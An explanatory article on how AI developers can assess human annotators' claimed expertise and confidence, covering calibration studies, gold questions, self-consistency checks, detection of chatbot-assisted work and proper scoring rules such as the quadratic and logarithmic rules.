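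Experts' confidence can fail to predict whether they are right. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) showed management research ideas to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The experts guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each idea, then rated their confidence and their familiarity with the topic. Neither rating predicted whether they were right, with correlations of 0.056 for confidence and 0.013 for familiarity (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among 174 junior researchers, the correlation for confidence was only 0.095.

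A model that Gong and colleagues trained on publication records got 59.2 percent right, compared with 41.6 percent for the experts' majority vote, so the task wasn't impossible. The trained models' confidence was higher when they were right. Editors may rarely find out whether guesses like these are correct, which would give them little chance to learn when to trust their own judgment. A journal's tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, so some "wrong" answers may have been sound judgments.

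In the last two studies, payment gave people little reason to rate carefully. The people who compared ChatGPT answers earned $14 an hour regardless of what they reported. Gong and colleagues offered participants 100 yuan, access to a research tool, or both.

Low confidence can also come from the question rather than the person. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people compared pieces of music and voted separately on which followed the instructions better and which sounded better. Their average confidence was about 3.7 when both votes went to the same piece and between 3.2 and 3.3 when the votes were split. If a developer had asked only for an overall winner, raters might well have been unsure because the two qualities favored different pieces. Splitting the question, as Coyne advises, would help in such cases, while sending the item to a more expert rater wouldn't.

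High agreement among confident judges doesn't prove that they are right, either. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares people's judgments of which stories were most alike with a language model's. When the model gave its highest confidence score, it agreed with people 94.6 percent of the time if they rated their own confidence 4 out of 5, and 97.0 percent if they rated it 5. Those may be the easy cases, or the model and the people may be noticing the same superficial similarities.

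People also use confidence scales differently. One provider's "very sure" may be right 95 percent of the time and another's 65 percent. *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-Reported Confidence Scores*, by Oyama, Baba and colleagues, presents a method that estimates these differences without an answer key. It first estimates the right answers from everyone's answers and confidence scores. It then uses those estimates to work out how accurate each worker is and how that worker's confidence differs between right and wrong answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In tests on image labeling and two-choice questions, using confidence this way made the combined answers more accurate. The method needs several people to answer the same items, which is expensive when they are specialists.

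### Choosing what to ask

To learn how sure someone is, a developer can ask for a probability or offer words such as "fairly sure". Words are quicker and may feel more natural, but "fairly sure" doesn't specify how often the person should be right, so a developer needs probabilities to measure calibration directly. When a provider chooses between two responses, the scale should run from 50 to 100 percent, because anyone below 50 should have picked the other response. A developer that already has verbal ratings can use gold questions to convert them to probabilities. For example, Samimi and colleagues' workers were right about 73 percent of the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. The developer should convert each person's ratings separately where there are enough gold answers.

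The developer must also decide whether to ask about every item or once about a whole type of task. In the relevance study, confidence in single judgments was informative but knowledge of the topic wasn't, which favors asking about items. The journal editors' experience suggests this won't hold everywhere. Asking about items also takes longer. If each rating takes five seconds, 1,000 comparisons require an extra 83 minutes, or $83 for someone earning $60 an hour. Asking once about a type of task adds almost no time or expense, and the answer can help decide who gets which work before there are any answers to rate. The question should name the narrowest type of task the developer has, such as "sales tax for online shops" instead of "tax".

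For a whole set of questions, asking for a score is better than asking for a rank. To estimate her rank, a provider has to judge other people as well as herself, which even good workers do badly. Across Gadiraju's tests, the top quarter overestimated other workers' scores by about 17 percentage points and the bottom quarter by about 9. On the easiest test, the bottom quarter overestimated their own scores by about 13 points and their ranks by nearly 20. A rank also depends on who else is in the group, so a lawyer near the top of a group of generalists could be near the bottom of a group of tax specialists. A developer that has everyone's scores can work out the ranking itself.

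### Rewriting "Are you an expert in tax law?"

"Expert" has no agreed threshold, so a provider can say yes without clearly lying and a developer can't show that she was wrong. "Tax law" is nearly as vague, since it covers everything from inheritance to customs duties. A better version describes the work and asks for a number:

> You will see 20 questions about income tax for small businesses in the United States, like the three samples below. Each has two answers, and one is correct. You may not look anything up. Someone who guessed every time would get about 10 right. How many of the 20 questions will you get right?

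The samples show providers what the work is like before they give a number. The rule against looking things up matters because a provider with a search engine or chatbot might correctly forecast 19 while knowing very little.

Mentioning the score from guessing also prevents a common confusion. A provider who knows 12 of the answers and guesses the other 8 should expect to get 4 of those right, for a total of 16. Without the reminder, she might say 12. In general, someone who knows *k* of the 20 answers should expect a score of

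*k* + (20 − *k*) ÷ 2 = 10 + *k* ÷ 2.

A forecast of 16 therefore means that she thinks she knows 12, and a forecast of 10 means that she thinks she knows none.

The number of items in a skill test also matters. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers recruited ten people with a professional background in writing or editing who often used language models, hoping to find some who could recognize AI-generated text. Only five passed a trial that required judging at least four of five articles correctly, and four of those five later passed a set of 60. The trial thus showed much about their skill that their backgrounds hadn't. But someone who guesses on five two-way questions has about a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right, compared with a less than 1 percent chance of getting at least 16 of 20.

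The developer can ask for the number before or after the test. A forecast made beforehand can help decide who should take the test at all, as in the film study. An estimate made afterward draws on the questions that the provider has just answered. Gadiraju's evidence supports these later estimates but doesn't show that forecasts work equally well. The new wording doesn't stop anyone from answering "20". It only lets the developer check the answer and, if it chooses, pay for it.

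### Asking before there is a job to win

Wessling and colleagues advise asking about traits in an earlier survey, which a developer can do in two steps. First, everyone who joins the platform fills in a profile that covers many skills and interests, most of them irrelevant to any planned work, so that no answer looks more valuable than another. Later, when a project needs tax lawyers, the developer searches the profiles and invites only the people who qualify. The invitation has a neutral title, such as "Compare pairs of written answers", and doesn't mention the requirement. People who don't qualify never see the project, so they can't change their answers to get in.

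Even when everyone is honest, some invitations will go to the wrong people. In a pool of 1,000 that includes 50 tax lawyers, suppose all the lawyers say so and 1 percent of the other 950 tick the box by accident. The developer will invite about 60 people, and 84 percent of them will be lawyers, compared with 21 percent when a fifth of the unqualified people lied to pass an open screening question.

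The procedure also can't fix a vague question. Hartmann recruited through a skill workers had listed on Prolific, much as the second step requires, and those workers did no better than the others. A profile should therefore ask about specific things people have done, such as whether they prepared a company's tax return in the past year.

The larger weakness is that the procedure depends on workers not knowing what profiles are for. Someone who ticks "law" and soon receives invitations to well-paid tasks can work out the connection and post it on a workers' forum. A worker who spends a week on tax questions will also guess why she was invited. Once a fifth of unqualified workers tick the box, the profile is no better than the open screening question.

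In AI training, many applicants have seen the advertised rates before they join, so they have a reason to claim a well-paid field in the first survey. The procedure is therefore most useful for people who filled in their profiles before their skill was in demand. A developer can protect those records by saving the date of every answer and asking for proof when someone later adds a valuable skill, though this creates extra work for people who really have just qualified. For newcomers, the developer can still use profiles to decide whom to invite to the 20-question test, but should assign work based on the test results.

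## Building checks that a self-assessment can be scored against

A developer can check a forecast such as "I'll get 16 of the 20 tax questions right" because each question has a correct answer. Many preference comparisons have no correct answer, and sensible people may disagree about which response is better. If a provider is 80 percent sure that response A is better than response B, the developer needs a later event that will count as her being right.

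One solution is to split the judgment, as Coyne advises, and score only the parts that have a definite answer. Another is to check providers on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, and assume that they take similar care over the rest. The developer can also compare a provider's choice with an expert's or with other providers' (the basis of peer prediction), or show the provider the same pair again later to see whether she chooses the same way. Whichever check it uses, the developer should name the outcome in the question. It can score an answer to "How likely is our pharmacist to choose A?" but may not be able to score an answer to "How sure are you that A is better?"

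### Choosing gold questions for preference comparisons

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. If people split evenly over a pair, a "wrong" choice doesn't show whether a provider was careless or disagreed. If gold questions stand out, providers can answer those carefully and rush through the rest.

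To find near-certain pairs, the researchers use an existing reward model. If the model gives the two responses scores of *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

The certainty of the prediction is 2 × |*p* − ½|, which runs from 0 to 1. A score gap of 4 gives a probability of 98 percent and a certainty of 0.96, while a gap of 0.5 gives 62 percent and 0.24. The developer takes the most certain pairs as candidates and has human experts review them. Liu and colleagues tried the method on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model matched the recorded choice for more than 90 percent of its most certain pairs, but some keys could still be wrong, so the review matters.

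This method is better suited to testing attention than expertise. When a reward model scores one response in a pair much higher than the other, the better response will often be obvious to any careful reader, so a generalist could pass without knowing any tax law. To test expertise, a developer needs pairs that specialists agree on and generalists often get wrong. It could find them by testing candidate pairs on some generalists and a few specialists whose credentials it has verified.

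Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person judged nine pairs of answers to troubling requests and picked the safer answer. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the checks were gold questions chosen by the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common survey technique called an *instructed attention check*. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

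| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues may be right that real gold questions are better at identifying good providers, but their evidence is weak. Each group gave only 315 scored answers, so the 4-point difference between the gaps has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of at least 5 points. One of the instructed checks also conflicted with the main instructions, which were to choose the safer response. It told people to select a response explaining how to humiliate a former partner, so some of the people who failed may have been reading carefully. With only two checks, someone who guesses will pass both a quarter of the time.

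### Showing the same pair twice

When there is no answer key, a developer can have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often the provider agrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works poorly when preferences vary. In their model, a provider judges a share *η* (eta) of pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. When careful, she chooses A with probability *p*, and the expert chooses A with probability *p*<sub>e</sub>. The chance that they agree is

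½ + 2*η*(*p* − ½)(*p*<sub>e</sub> − ½).

If both probabilities are 60 percent, a provider who is always careful will agree with the expert 52 percent of the time and one who always guesses will agree 50 percent, so the expert's answers barely help to tell them apart. If both are 95 percent, the careful provider's agreement rises to about 90 percent.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many pairs an expert would have to inspect to identify careless providers reliably, even with the best possible test. The number was 100 to 500 pairs per provider on three of four preference datasets, and much lower on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. If a provider judges 1,000 pairs a week, the expert might have to redo a few hundred of them every week, and it might make as much sense for the developer to hire the expert to judge the pairs instead.

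The researchers propose *self-consistency monitoring* instead, in which the developer shows a provider some pairs twice and counts how often she makes the same choice. When she guesses, her two choices match half the time. When she is careful, she may still change her mind, with a probability the researchers write as *δ*/2 (delta over two). Her choices therefore match with probability

½ + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2.

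If careful providers change 5 percent of their answers, then *δ* is 0.1, and a provider who is careful on 80 percent of pairs will match her earlier choice 86 percent of the time.

Under this model, repeating pairs is better than asking an expert when 1 − *δ* is greater than the average of 4(*p* − ½)(*p*<sub>e</sub> − ½). That average is 0.04 for the 60 percent pairs, so repetition easily meets this condition. For the 95 percent pairs it is 0.81, and repetition is better only if careful people change fewer than about 10 percent of their answers.

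Real people may change their minds more often than that. When people in the small ChatGPT study judged pairs a second time, they picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases. If they were careful every time, *δ* was about 0.64. Repetition would then be a better check than an expert only on pairs where opinion was split about 80 to 20 or more evenly. Liu and colleagues assumed in their payment simulations that careful people change just 1 percent of their answers, but reported a similar pattern at higher rates.

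A developer also can't tell carelessness from a change of mind using the match rate alone. A rate of 86 percent could come from someone who is careful on 80 percent of pairs and occasionally reconsiders, or from someone who is careful on 72 percent and never reconsiders. The rate is therefore more useful for comparing providers who judged the same pairs than for measuring how careful any one of them is.

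The biggest weakness of self-consistency checks is that people can be consistent and wrong. Someone who always picks the longer response will match her earlier choices, and so will someone who sincerely misunderstands tax law. The checks can expose random clicking but can't verify a claim of expertise. A developer that uses them should leave enough time between repeats for people to forget their first answer. It should also swap the order of the two responses, so that someone who always clicks on the left doesn't appear consistent.

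### How many checks a developer needs

If a provider's true accuracy is *a* and the developer checks *n* of her answers, the standard error of her measured accuracy is √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n*). For a provider who is right 80 percent of the time, this gives:

| Answers checked | Standard error | Range that contains about 95% of measured scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 points | 62% to 98% |
| 50 | 6 points | 69% to 91% |
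| 100 | 4 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 2 points | 76% to 84% |

Halving the sampling error in a score takes four times as many checks. Twenty checks are enough to separate most experts from people who are guessing, but not to rank competent people. If one provider is right 80 percent of the time and another 90 percent, the difference between their scores on 20 checks each has a standard error of 11 points, which is larger than the real difference between them. A pass mark of 80 percent is also unreliable with so few checks. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time has a 24 percent chance of reaching it on 20 checks, but only about a 2 percent chance on 100.

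Few applicants will answer 100 unpaid questions, so a developer can instead use a short test for admission and mix gold questions into the paid work. If one item in ten is a gold question, a provider who judges 1,000 pairs a week will answer 100 of them in her first week, and the developer will spend a tenth of her wages on them.

Sometimes the developer wants to know whether a batch of finished work is good enough, regardless of the provider's general skill. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) describes two ways to decide how much of a batch to inspect. One is to inspect enough items to estimate the error rate with a chosen precision. The other is *acceptance sampling*, a method from manufacturing in which the developer accepts the batch if a sample contains no more than a set number of errors. Small batches need fewer checks than the table shows.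 Inspecting 100 items from a batch of 200 leaves only the other 100 uncertain, which cuts the standard error from 4 points to just under 3.

### Turning the results into pay

*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares two ways to pay providers based on *n* checks. With a *pass-or-fail bonus*, a provider earns a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if she passes enough checks. With *linear pay*, each check she passes adds the same amount. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the developer sees exactly how careful the provider is. They prove that the developer's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the bonus and 1/*n* with linear pay. They also prove that no other contract can improve on the 1/*n* rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall by a little more than half with the bonus and by three quarters with linear pay.

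The shortfall exists because providers dislike risk. A careful provider can still fail some checks through bad luck, so the developer has to offer her more money before she will accept pay that depends on them. This extra cost is roughly proportional to the variance of her pay. Linear pay depends on the average of *n* checks, so its variance falls as 1/*n*.

When the developer pays a bonus for passing, a provider's risk of missing it shrinks only as 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of checks. The risk would fall exponentially if her care stayed fixed at a level above the pass mark, but she can respond to a more accurate test by taking less care. With 20 checks she needs to aim well above the pass mark to be safe, while with 400 she can aim just above it and save the effort. The developer can raise the pass mark to restore the level of care it wants, but she will still be close enough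 to the mark to miss the bonus occasionally.

These formulas describe how fast each shortfall shrinks, not how large it is, so they don't show which contract is better with only 20 checks. If providers cared only about their average pay, the right linear contract would reach the ideal with any number of checks, but people who go weeks without work seem unlikely to care only about the average. Liu and colleagues also point out in the paper on gold questions that a bonus's pass mark gives the developer clearer control over how much care people take. The researchers haven't compared the two contracts on people, since everyone in their Prolific experiment was offered a pass-or-fail bonus. Both contracts reward providers for taking more care, but neither can give them expertise they lack.

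### Bad keys and leaked questions

Errors in an answer key make good providers look worse than they are. If 10 percent of the keys for two-choice questions are wrong at random, someone who is right 95 percent of the time will score 86 percent, and someone who is right 80 percent of the time will score 74 percent. Errors that aren't random do more damage. If the key reflects a popular misconception about tax, generalists will pass a check that tax lawyers fail. Developers should let providers challenge a key and review any gold question that their most accurate providers keep getting "wrong".

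Some keys record only the developer's taste. One pair in the Prolific experiment was about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response said there was no legal way, and the other suggested works in the public domain. A lawyer might prefer the second because it is more accurate, while a cautious company might prefer the first. By the agreement formula above, a careful provider who would choose A 30 percent of the time and an expert who would choose it 80 percent of the time agree on only 38 percent of such pairs. A provider who guesses would agree with the expert on 50 percent and so earn more. Scoring people against such a key is acceptable if the developer openly wants them to predict its policy, but the developer shouldn't treat the score as a measure of expertise.

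Gold questions can also leak. Suppose 500 providers each answer 20 gold questions from a set of 50. Each gold question would reach 200 people, while an ordinary pair might reach three, so a few workers comparing notes could spot the repeats. With 2,000 gold questions, each would reach only five people. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, to monitor one provider, and warn that having too few makes the system easier to attack. A large project probably needs many more in total, and should keep retiring old ones.

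### Providers who pass with AI

A provider can also pass a test by giving the questions to a chatbot. Her score then measures how well she and the chatbot do together or, if she only copies its answers, how well the chatbot does alone. A provider who copies might score 90 percent on the gold questions but only 60 percent on the harder questions the developer is hiring people for. Using a reward model to choose the gold questions makes such a gap more likely, because it selects questions that are easy for an AI model. A developer can run current chatbots on its candidate questions and drop the ones they answer correctly, but it will have to repeat this with each new model, and fewer questions will remain each time.

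Estimates of how many people use AI depend on what researchers count. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33 to 46 percent of MTurk workers used language models for a summarizing task. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, says the company studied 5,200 people on ten platforms and flagged at most 1 percent of responses as coming from AI agents on every platform except MTurk. An AI agent here is software that completes the whole survey, so the figure leaves out people who consult a chatbot. It may also miss some agents, because when Prolific tested real ones, they matched or beat people on nearly every quality measure.

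Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to different versions of a summarizing task. The researchers estimated that 27.6 percent used a language model when no precautions were taken. Directly asking people not to, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, lowered this to 15.9 percent. A vague request for a summary "in your own words" had little effect. Chatbots can now read images, so that obstacle is probably weaker today. Workers who were directly asked not to use AI included less of the essential information in their summaries.

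Asking people whether they used AI is less reliable, because they have reason to lie about that too. In the same experiment, 31 workers left strong evidence of using a language model, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website, but only 11 of them admitted it.

Software for detecting AI text does badly against careful cheats. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had AI agents imitate particular survey respondents. Given one human and one AI response, the best existing detectors would rate the AI response as more suspicious 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A method that looked for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as unusually uniform lengths, raised this to 75 percent. It caught 27.7 percent of the agents when set to wrongly flag 5 percent of people. If 100 of 1,000 providers submitted AI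 answers like these, it would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag 45 honest providers. It also needs several written answers from each person, so it can't help when providers only click on the better response.

Video checks have been better at detecting AI agents. The Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* describes one in which people type four numbers shown one after another in a short video. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17 percent of 240 runs by AI agents. But a person can pass a video check and then ask a chatbot about tax law. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting in two stages, with a broad first study and a main study open only to people who did well on the first study's quality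 checks. Someone who consults a chatbot between checks could still get through both stages.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review in a psychology journal, warns that nobody has independently tested the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to beat them. It rates settings with supervision or identity verification as lower risk. A developer could therefore give providers a second, shorter test over a video call, with their screens shared. If someone scored 95 percent at home and 65 percent on 20 similar questions under supervision, the developer would have reason to ask why, though nerves and bad luck can also lower a score.

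A supervised test measures what a provider knows without help, which matters most if the developer wants judgments that are independent of existing models. If the developer allows AI on the job, it should allow the same tools in the test and also test the chatbot alone. A provider who scores 92 percent with a chatbot that scores 90 percent by itself is adding very little, and on a 100-question test even that difference could be due to chance.

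## Paying for honest confidence with proper scoring rules

A developer with reliable gold questions can pay for confidence reports as well as for correct answers. A provider picks one of two responses and says how sure she is, from 50 to 100 percent. If the item is a gold question, the developer pays her based on her stated confidence and whether she was right. Finding a formula that rewards honesty is difficult because some that look fair reward exaggeration.

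### A rule that looks fair and isn't

Suppose the developer writes the stated confidence as a number *r* between 0 and 1, and pays *r* dollars when the provider is right and 1 − *r* dollars when she is wrong. Someone who says 0.7 gets 70 cents or 30 cents. A provider who really is 70 percent sure therefore expects

0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents

for telling the truth. If she says 1, she gets a dollar when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, so she expects 70 cents.

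In general, someone whose true belief is *p* expects 1 − *p* + (2*p* − 1)*r* dollars. When *p* is above one half, this amount increases with *r*, so anyone who thinks they are doing even slightly better than guessing maximizes their expected pay by claiming to be certain. The developer then learns nothing from the reports about how confident people really are.

### What makes a rule proper

A *scoring rule* consists of two payments, *S*(*r*, 1) when the provider is right and *S*(*r*, 0) when she is wrong. If her true belief is *p*, her expected pay for reporting *r* is

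*p* × *S*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *p*) × *S*(*r*, 0).

The rule is *proper* if reporting *r* = *p* earns at least as much as any other report, whatever *p* is. It is *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. A flat hourly wage is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same whatever the provider reports.

These rules come from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "hedging" to improve their scores instead of saying what they thought would happen. Brier proposed scoring each forecast by its squared error, which leaves them no reason to hedge. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so saying "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42. The forecasters did better than that because they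 could partly tell the wet occasions from the dry ones.

The statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971 what all proper scoring rules have in common, building on earlier work by John McCarthy. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, made the result rigorous and extended it to many other kinds of forecast.

### The quadratic rule

Brier's score becomes a payment rule if the developer starts from a dollar and subtracts the squared error. The *quadratic rule* pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars when the provider is right and 1 − *r*² when she is wrong. Her expected pay is

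*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p* + 2*pr* − *r*²,

which is the same as

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The provider controls only the last term. It is zero when she reports her true belief, and any other report reduces her expected pay by the square of the difference. The table shows this for a provider who is 70 percent sure.

| Report | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay | Expected pay under the first rule |
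|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75¢ | 75¢ | 75¢ | 50¢ |
| 60% | 84¢ | 64¢ | 78¢ | 54¢ |
| 70% | 91¢ | 51¢ | 79¢ | 58¢ |
| 80% | 96¢ | 36¢ | 78¢ | 62¢ |
| 90% | 99¢ | 19¢ | 75¢ | 66¢ |
| 100% | 100¢ | 0¢ | 70¢ | 70¢ |

The rule works as if the provider were buying tickets, an idea adapted from Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), *A Penny for Your Thoughts*. She starts with 75 cents and a report of 50 percent. Each ticket raises her report by one percentage point and pays 2 cents if her answer is right. The first ticket costs about 1 cent, and the price rises steadily to 2 cents at 100 percent. If she is 70 percent sure, a ticket is worth 1.4 cents to her on average, so she should stop buying when the price reaches 1.4 cents, at a report of 70 percent. By then she has spent 24 cents on 20 tickets, so she ends up with 91 cents if she is right and 51 cents if she is wrong, as in the table.

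The rule also pays more to people who know more. An honest provider expects to earn 75 cents per question when she is guessing, 79 cents when she is 70 percent sure and 91 cents when she is 90 percent sure. Someone who sincerely believes she is right 90 percent of the time, but is right only 70 percent of the time, will report 90 percent and earn 75 cents on average, 4 cents less than if she had reported 70 percent.

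### Small exaggerations are cheap

The average penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so it is tiny for small ones. With a dollar at stake, overstating confidence by 5 percentage points costs an average of a quarter of a cent, by 10 points 1 cent, and by 30 points 9 cents.

Almost any outside reward for sounding expert is larger than the loss from slightly overstating confidence. Suppose a project promotes people from $20 to $60 an hour if their average stated confidence is above 80 percent. A provider who averages 76 percent can qualify by adding 5 points to every report. This costs her 25 cents over 100 gold questions, while the promotion earns her an extra $40 in the first hour.

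The reward can also be more gradual. Suppose a provider thinks that each extra percentage point of stated confidence is worth 0.2 cents to her, because confident people get more work. Going from 70 to 80 percent then gains her 2 cents and costs her 1. More generally, if the outside reward is *k* dollars for each full unit of *r* and the developer multiplies the quadratic rule by a stake of *A* dollars, her best report is

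*p* + *k* ÷ (2*A*),

up to a maximum of 1. In the example *k* is 0.2 and *A* is 1, so she exaggerates by 10 points. Doubling the stake would halve the exaggeration.

Gold questions make the problem worse if they are only a tenth of the items. The provider can't tell which items are gold questions, so a dollar at stake on each one works like 10 cents on every item. If sounding confident helps her on every item, the same outside reward now leads her to claim certainty whenever she is better than guessing. To hold the exaggeration to 10 points, the developer would have to stake $10 on each gold question. Someone who always said "50 percent" would then collect $7.50 per gold question, or $750 if she answered 100 of them in a week.

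The developer can avoid paying people for guessing. A proper rule stays proper if the developer adds or subtracts a fixed amount from every payment, or multiplies every payment by the same positive number. Subtracting 75 cents from each payment under the original quadratic rule and multiplying the result by four gives a version that pays nothing for a report of 50 percent and $1 for being certain and right. But someone who is certain and wrong now loses $3. The developer could deduct losses from a bonus fund set up in advance, though providers may not want a job in which they can lose money they thought they had.

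### The logarithmic rule

The other well-known proper rule uses logarithms. A version on the same scale pays 1 + log₂ *r* dollars when the provider is right and 1 + log₂(1 − *r*) when she is wrong.

| Report | Quadratic, right | Quadratic, wrong | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $0.64 | −$0.96 | $0.49 | −$0.74 |
| 90% | $0.96 | −$2.24 | $0.85 | −$2.32 |
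| 99% | $1.00 | −$2.92 | $0.99 | −$5.64 |
| 100% | $1.00 | −$3.00 | $1.00 | unlimited loss |

The two rules are similar for moderate confidence but very different near certainty. Under the quadratic rule, someone who is 99 percent sure and says "100 percent" loses 0.04 cents on average. Under the logarithmic rule, she risks an infinite penalty. This harsher penalty would help a developer who needed to distinguish a 1 percent chance of a dangerous drug dose from a 0.1 percent chance. But Schlag and colleagues report that the economist Reinhard Selten criticized the logarithmic rule for being so sensitive to small mistakes about small probabilities.

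Nobody can collect an unlimited penalty, so a developer has to limit it. Ending the scale at 99 percent works better than capping losses. Providers who are surer than that will report 99 percent, and everyone else still has a reason to be exact. If the developer instead capped losses at $5.64, saying "100 percent" would cost a provider no more than saying "99 percent" when she was wrong, and would earn her slightly more when she was right. Anyone more than about 97 percent sure would then do best by claiming certainty.

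### Every report is a bet

There are infinitely many proper rules, and a graph can show how to build them. Under the original quadratic rule, reporting 70 percent means accepting a bet that pays 91 cents if the answer is right and 51 cents if it is wrong. On a graph of expected pay against the provider's belief *p*, this bet is a straight line that rises from 51 cents at *p* = 0 to 91 cents at *p* = 1. Every other report has its own line, and the provider maximizes her expected pay by choosing the report whose line is highest at her belief.

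The highest line at each value of *p* traces a curve, *G*(*p*), that is *convex*, meaning it bends upward. For the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). The line for 70 percent touches the curve at *p* = 0.7, at a height of 79 cents, and lies below it everywhere else. If a provider with a different belief chooses that line, her expected pay falls by the gap between the line and the curve at her belief.

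Savage's result is that a rule is proper exactly when its lines touch a convex curve in this way, each at its own report. A developer can therefore draw any convex curve and read a proper rule off it. If *G*′(*r*) is the slope of the curve at *r*, Gneiting and Raftery give the payments as

*S*(*r*, 1) = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) and *S*(*r*, 0) = *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*).

The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. For the rule that paid *r* or 1 − *r*, the lines all cross at *p* = ½, so only the lines for reports of 0 and 1 are ever highest. This is why nobody who wants to maximize their average pay would report anything in between.

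### Putting the incentive where it matters

The more sharply the curve bends at some level of confidence, the more a provider loses by misreporting there. A developer whose decision depends on a particular level can choose a curve that bends sharply at that level. For example, a developer that sends an answer to a second reviewer whenever the provider is less than 80 percent sure needs to know whether she is above or below 80 percent, but not whether she is 55 or 65 percent sure.

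It could then offer a single choice between 80 cents for certain and a dollar if her answer is right. The dollar is better only if she is more than 80 percent sure. The curve for this rule is flat up to 80 percent and then turns sharply upward. If she is 75 percent sure and takes the gamble, she expects 75 cents instead of 80, a loss of 5 cents. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 80 percent instead of 75 would lose her only a quarter of a cent on average.

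This makes a large difference when providers have something to gain by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose avoiding a review is worth 2 cents to a provider. Under the quadratic rule, anyone between 66 and 80 percent sure does best by reporting 80 percent, whereas with the single choice, only people between 78 and 80 percent sure gain by exaggerating.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) recommends bending the curve most sharply where the decision changes. Misreports close to the threshold do little harm, because either decision is about equally good for the developer when the provider is 79 percent sure. Skipping review of an answer that has a one in three chance of being wrong does more harm.

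Mark Schervish, another statistician, showed that every proper rule for yes-or-no events is equivalent to a collection of such choices at different thresholds. The rules differ in how much money is at stake at each threshold. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the quadratic rule gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic rule weights a threshold *q* by 1 ÷ [*q*(1 − *q*)], so the threshold at 99 percent gets about 25 times as much weight as the one at 50 percent.

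Concentrating the incentive at one confidence level weakens it at others. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, shows that when payments must stay between fixed limits, the curve's total bend is limited. The quadratic rule spreads that bend evenly, so any other rule must have a weaker incentive somewhere. With the single choice at 80 percent, a provider can't tell the developer whether she is 85 or 99 percent sure. If the developer wants to use confidence to weight answers in training as well as to decide which to review, it could put half the money on the quadratic rule and half on the choice at 80 percent. Someone who was 75 percent sure and claimed 80 would then lose about 2.6 cents on average, and the more detailed report would still affect her pay.

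### Providers who dislike risk

So far we have assumed that providers care only about their average pay, but most people also prefer a safe payment to a risky one with the same average. The quadratic rule offers them a safe choice, because a report of 50 percent pays 75 cents whether the provider is right or wrong. The gap between the two payments grows as her report rises, from nothing at 50 percent to a dollar at 100 percent. A risk-averse provider will therefore report a confidence closer to 50 percent than her true confidence.

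The size of the effect depends on how much she dislikes risk. Suppose she values a payment by its square root, so that $4 is worth only twice as much to her as $1. Her best report is then about 65 percent when she is 70 percent sure, and about 83 percent when she is 90 percent sure. An expert who dislikes risk could therefore look less confident than someone who knows less but minds risk less, and the developer couldn't tell from the reports whether low confidence came from doubt or from dislike of risk.

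Healy describes two remedies that Savage suggested. One is to keep the payments small, since few people worry about the risk of losing a few cents. But payments need to be large to outweigh the rewards for exaggerating. The other is to pay in chances of winning a prize. Later researchers added a third, which is to measure each person's attitude to risk separately and correct their reports for it.

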